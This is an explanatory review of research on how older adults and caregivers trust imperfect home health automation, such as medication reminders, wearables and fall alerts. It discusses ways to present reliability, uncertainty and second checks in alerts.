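In *A Model of Trust and Reliance of Automation Technology for Older Users*, Ho, Kiff and colleagues describe a simulation in which a computer told people which medicines to take, when and at what dose. Older participants trusted the computer more than younger ones did and made more mistakes, missing doses it failed to announce and taking wrong amounts it recommended. They often did this even when the computer was right only 67.5% of the time.

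Older participants checked the computer at least as much as younger ones, so inattention is an unlikely explanation. Ho and colleagues suggest that memory matters more. To notice a wrong dose, a person has to remember the right one, and people who need reminders may not remember it. Workload may also contribute. When managing three tasks, older people relied more on faulty automation than younger people did, but studies with one or two tasks found no difference.

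*The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians’ Trust* tested displays that automated vehicles use to signal to pedestrians. Older participants trusted the displays more than younger ones, but after malfunctions, average trust across both groups fell below its starting level. *Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles* notes that older adults tend to over-trust automation in experiments but have more negative opinions of self-driving cars in surveys.

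*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* reports that most studies of alarm systems find people use them too little, so that the person and the system together do worse than the system would alone. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* suggests that people expect automation to be perfect and then judge it too harshly when it makes a mistake. A home service has to guard against both too much trust and too little, possibly in the same person.

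### From the laboratory to the home

Participants in these experiments typically face many alerts in an hour, and mistakes do not affect their health. At home, the condition may be present on one day in fifty, and the owner may never learn whether an alert was right. People can often recognise a false fall alarm or an unnecessary medication reminder, so those errors probably affect trust at home much as they do in the experiments. Misses are much harder to notice, so unjustified trust in a silent sensor may be more common at home than in the laboratory.

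The only home trial described by Ho and colleagues found both distrust and reliance. In 2003, their employer, Honeywell, installed a monitoring system called I.L.S.A. in eleven older people's homes for about five months. One woman got a reminder for a medicine she had taken half an hour earlier. She had taken it one minute outside the period when the software would count the dose, so the system was working as designed, but to her it was wrong. At least one resident said she did not trust the system. Most residents still looked at its reports every day after several months.

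Ho and colleagues conclude that accuracy close to 100% may be best for older users, even though people tend to stop checking a system that is almost always right. That accuracy is a reasonable goal for a medication reminder but unrealistic for a service that predicts infections from trips to the bathroom. A service like the latter therefore has to help people judge its messages.

### Signal-quality indicators

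Meng and colleagues argue that people should see evidence of reliability when they judge a reading, for example beside a graph or in an alert, and not only on a help page. They suggest showing how well the sensor touches the skin, how long the person wore the device and when confidence is low. They have not tested these ideas.

An indicator of how much data the sensor has collected is most useful when the absence of an alert could mean either a good result or missing data, as with Apple's hypertension feature. A message such as "Worn on 9 of the last 30 days, so we could not check for signs of high blood pressure" would tell the wearer that data was missing. This is a form of abstention, and the wearer can respond by wearing the device more often.

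A clean signal can still produce a wrong answer. Someone who lies awake without moving gives a sleep tracker an excellent pulse signal, but the software may still record sleep. Green signal-quality bars beside that night's score would make the mistake more convincing. A maker also risks losing customers by showing gaps in the data, because participants in China took constant updates as evidence that a device was working. The safest indicator shows when data is missing without suggesting that complete data is accurate.

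### Reliability stated by situation

An app could tell users that heart rate readings are most accurate at rest, or that the step count may be too low if they use a walking frame. Users already make up such rules themselves, and some may be wrong.

Ho and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants had to find faults on three machines, one of which had 60% of the faults and another only 10%. Younger adults learned to check the least reliable machine first, but older adults did not. This supports having the interface tell older people directly which readings to doubt, since they may not learn this from experience.

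To warn users when a reading may be wrong, the maker has to know when that happens. Researchers have validated only a small fraction of the measurements that wearables offer, and an average for a situation can be badly wrong for one person. Users would also struggle to remember a long list of exceptions, so it is more practical to show one sentence, such as "Steps may be too low when you use your frame", beside the affected reading.

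### Uncertainty in words or numbers

Words are easy to read, but the same word can cover very different probabilities. Apple's notification warns 25-year-olds and 70-year-olds alike of "possible hypertension", but the chance of having it after an alert is 47% at age 25 and 81% at age 70. The wearer cannot tell from the word "possible" which figure applies.

People understand numbers better as counts than as probabilities. Schuler describes a study in which 48 physicians estimated how likely a disease was after a positive test. They were right in 10% of cases when given probabilities and in 46% when given counts of patients. An interface can spare people the calculation by giving the result: "Of 100 people over 60 who get no alert, about 34 have high blood pressure." This would address false reassurance more directly than a general warning during setup.

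It is less clear that numbers lead to better decisions. In one experiment that Schuler reviews, people relied on a device for identifying soldiers more appropriately when they knew its positive predictive value. In another, telling people an aid's sensitivity and specificity did not improve their performance. This may be because people cannot tell from those figures alone how likely a particular alert is to be right, but the two tasks also differed in other ways. In Schuler's own experiments, people who were given information about an aid's accuracy adjusted their behaviour only slightly faster than people who were not.

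The interface can also explain how the software reached its conclusion. *Ambient Assisted Living*, a review of 108 articles by Jovanovic, Mitrov and colleagues, recommends that future systems explain their decisions to users. However, *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* found that an explanation raised trust in an automated aid from 5.0 to 5.5 out of 7 without significantly changing how often people followed it. Overall, participants followed 71% of its wrong recommendations. For a home sensor, telling users that "about 3 in 10 of these messages are right" is probably more useful than explaining the algorithm.

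### Labels for wellness prompts and clinical alerts

Participants in China often took automatic prompts as a sign that the device was thinking for them. Someone who believes this could take a suggestion to stretch as seriously as a warning about blood pressure. Meng and colleagues therefore propose labels that distinguish wellness prompts, rough suggestions and alerts backed by clinical evidence.

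Labelling a health feature does not remove the need to show users its error rate. Apple's hypertension notification would qualify as a clinical alert, but about half of the alerts that young wearers receive are probably wrong, so the label could make them trust it too much. Disclaimers on wellness products also have limits. Some people used WHOOP's blood pressure feature to monitor hypertension despite its disclaimer.

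A maker that tests labels should measure what people do after an alert, not just ask whether they trust it. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people's trust ratings accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in how often they followed an automated aid's advice.

### A quick second check

Giving people a way to check an alert has the best experimental support of these features. In the chemical plant experiments, participants who could check the alarms were much less likely to follow nearly all of them or to ignore nearly all of them. Schuler also combined results from 22 studies of how people respond to imperfect aids. People tended to check alerts when fewer than about 70% were correct and to follow them without checking above that level. They tended to trust silence without checking once it was correct more than about 60% of the time. Both thresholds are rough because they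 come from only three articles on alerts and two on silence.

A home service can include a check in its message. A wrong medication reminder is dangerous because the user may not remember whether she has already taken her pills, so the reminder can prompt her to look in her pill organiser first. If that day's compartment is empty, she knows not to take a second dose. A blood pressure alert can prompt her to take a reading with a cuff. The check has to use different information, because a second reading from the same loose watch may repeat the first mistake.

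Ho and colleagues point out that verifying automation adds a task, sometimes a difficult one, and that people with too much to do may follow the advice without checking it. When a sensor sends no message, nothing prompts the user to check it, so the service has to schedule a check, such as a yearly cuff reading whether or not the watch has sent an alert.

### A limit on messages

The student experiment and the fading response to walking suggestions are both reasons to send fewer messages. But dropping messages at random to stay under a cap does not make the remaining ones more likely to be correct. The invented water sensor sends an average of 2.1 correct and 5.4 false messages a month. If the service randomly drops all but four, the owner gets about 1.1 correct and 2.9 false. The share of correct messages is still 28%, and about half the useful reminders are lost.

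Raising the threshold for an alert would remove more false messages than correct ones, but it would also leave more dry days without a warning. It is better to use extra information about whether the person needs the message. I.L.S.A. reminded people about a medicine only after they seemed to have forgotten it. Those who responded well tended to keep taking their medicines for two weeks after the reminders stopped, although the group was too small for firm conclusions.

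Any daily limit on messages should apply to routine suggestions but not to urgent alerts, because a person who has already received her three messages may still fall in the evening.

### When a carer receives the advice

None of these features helps someone who cannot understand or remember the message. People with dementia vary greatly in how much they can understand and remember, and someone who can decide whether to take a walk may be unable to judge a warning about her heart. A carer then has to weigh the advice, often while doing something else.

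In *We Are the Dirty Hands*, Green, Ruth and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professional caregivers in the US about an imagined system that predicts falls. Eighteen were aides in older people's homes, and six were certified nursing assistants in care facilities. In a short film, the system predicts that Mr Jones is at risk of falling, tells him to sit down and alerts his aide, Maria, who is doing the laundry. Maria then does a balance exercise with him.

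Maria has two tasks at once, like the students with the joystick and the gauge. If most alerts are false, she will probably respond more slowly to the correct ones, and each interruption takes time from her other work.

The caregivers expected the system to add to their work, because they would have to learn to use it, explain it to reluctant clients and perhaps enter data for people who could not. They also expected to be blamed if something went wrong. One aide had been blamed after she pressed a button on an unfamiliar toilet with a built-in water jet and the hot water burned her client. Most of the nursing assistants doubted that people with dementia could use the system themselves.

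Green and colleagues conclude that receiving an alert should not make a caregiver responsible for deciding what it means medically. The alert should explain what she can do within her role and when to refer the matter to someone else. The same alert may need different instructions for a nursing assistant, who usually has a supervisor nearby, and a home aide, who may be alone.

For a possible urinary tract infection, the service could ask an aide whether the client is more confused than yesterday or has pain when she urinates, and send the answers to a nurse. The aide supplies observations that a motion detector cannot make, and the nurse decides whether to order a test. This works only if a nurse is available to respond. The aide may also lack basic facts about the client. One aide had heard from a family friend that a client had Alzheimer's disease, but the client had schizophrenia and bipolar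 disorder.

Fear of blame could also change how caregivers respond. If an agency can see every alert an aide dismisses, she has good reason to pass them all on, even those she believes are false. The nurse then loses the benefit of her judgement. Some participants wanted cameras as a quick second check on what a client was really doing, but others feared that families or employers would misread the footage. Green and colleagues recommend showing caregivers when someone is watching and letting them add context to the record.

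Alerts may need to be silent in the client's room. Two of the aides said that sounds from sensors could frighten or confuse older people. A spoken warning could distress someone with dementia without leading to any useful action, so a message to the carer's phone may be better.

Participants were reacting to an imagined system, so the study cannot show whether the proposed alerts would work. All the home aides were Pacific Islanders, and no older people took part, so it also cannot show what clients would want.

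A plan made in advance could give clients more say. *Stakeholder Perspectives on Humanistic Implementation of Computer Perception in Healthcare* (Kostick-Quenet, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for sensors in mental health care, based on 102 interviews with teenage patients, their carers, clinicians and others. The patient and care team would agree on what to monitor, which readings call for action and what to do when a reading conflicts with the patient's own experience. The interviews did not cover dementia care, but the idea could suit someone in the early stages of dementia. While she can still explain her reasons, she could decide, for example, that alerts about her nights should go to her daughter and that there should be no camera in the bedroom.
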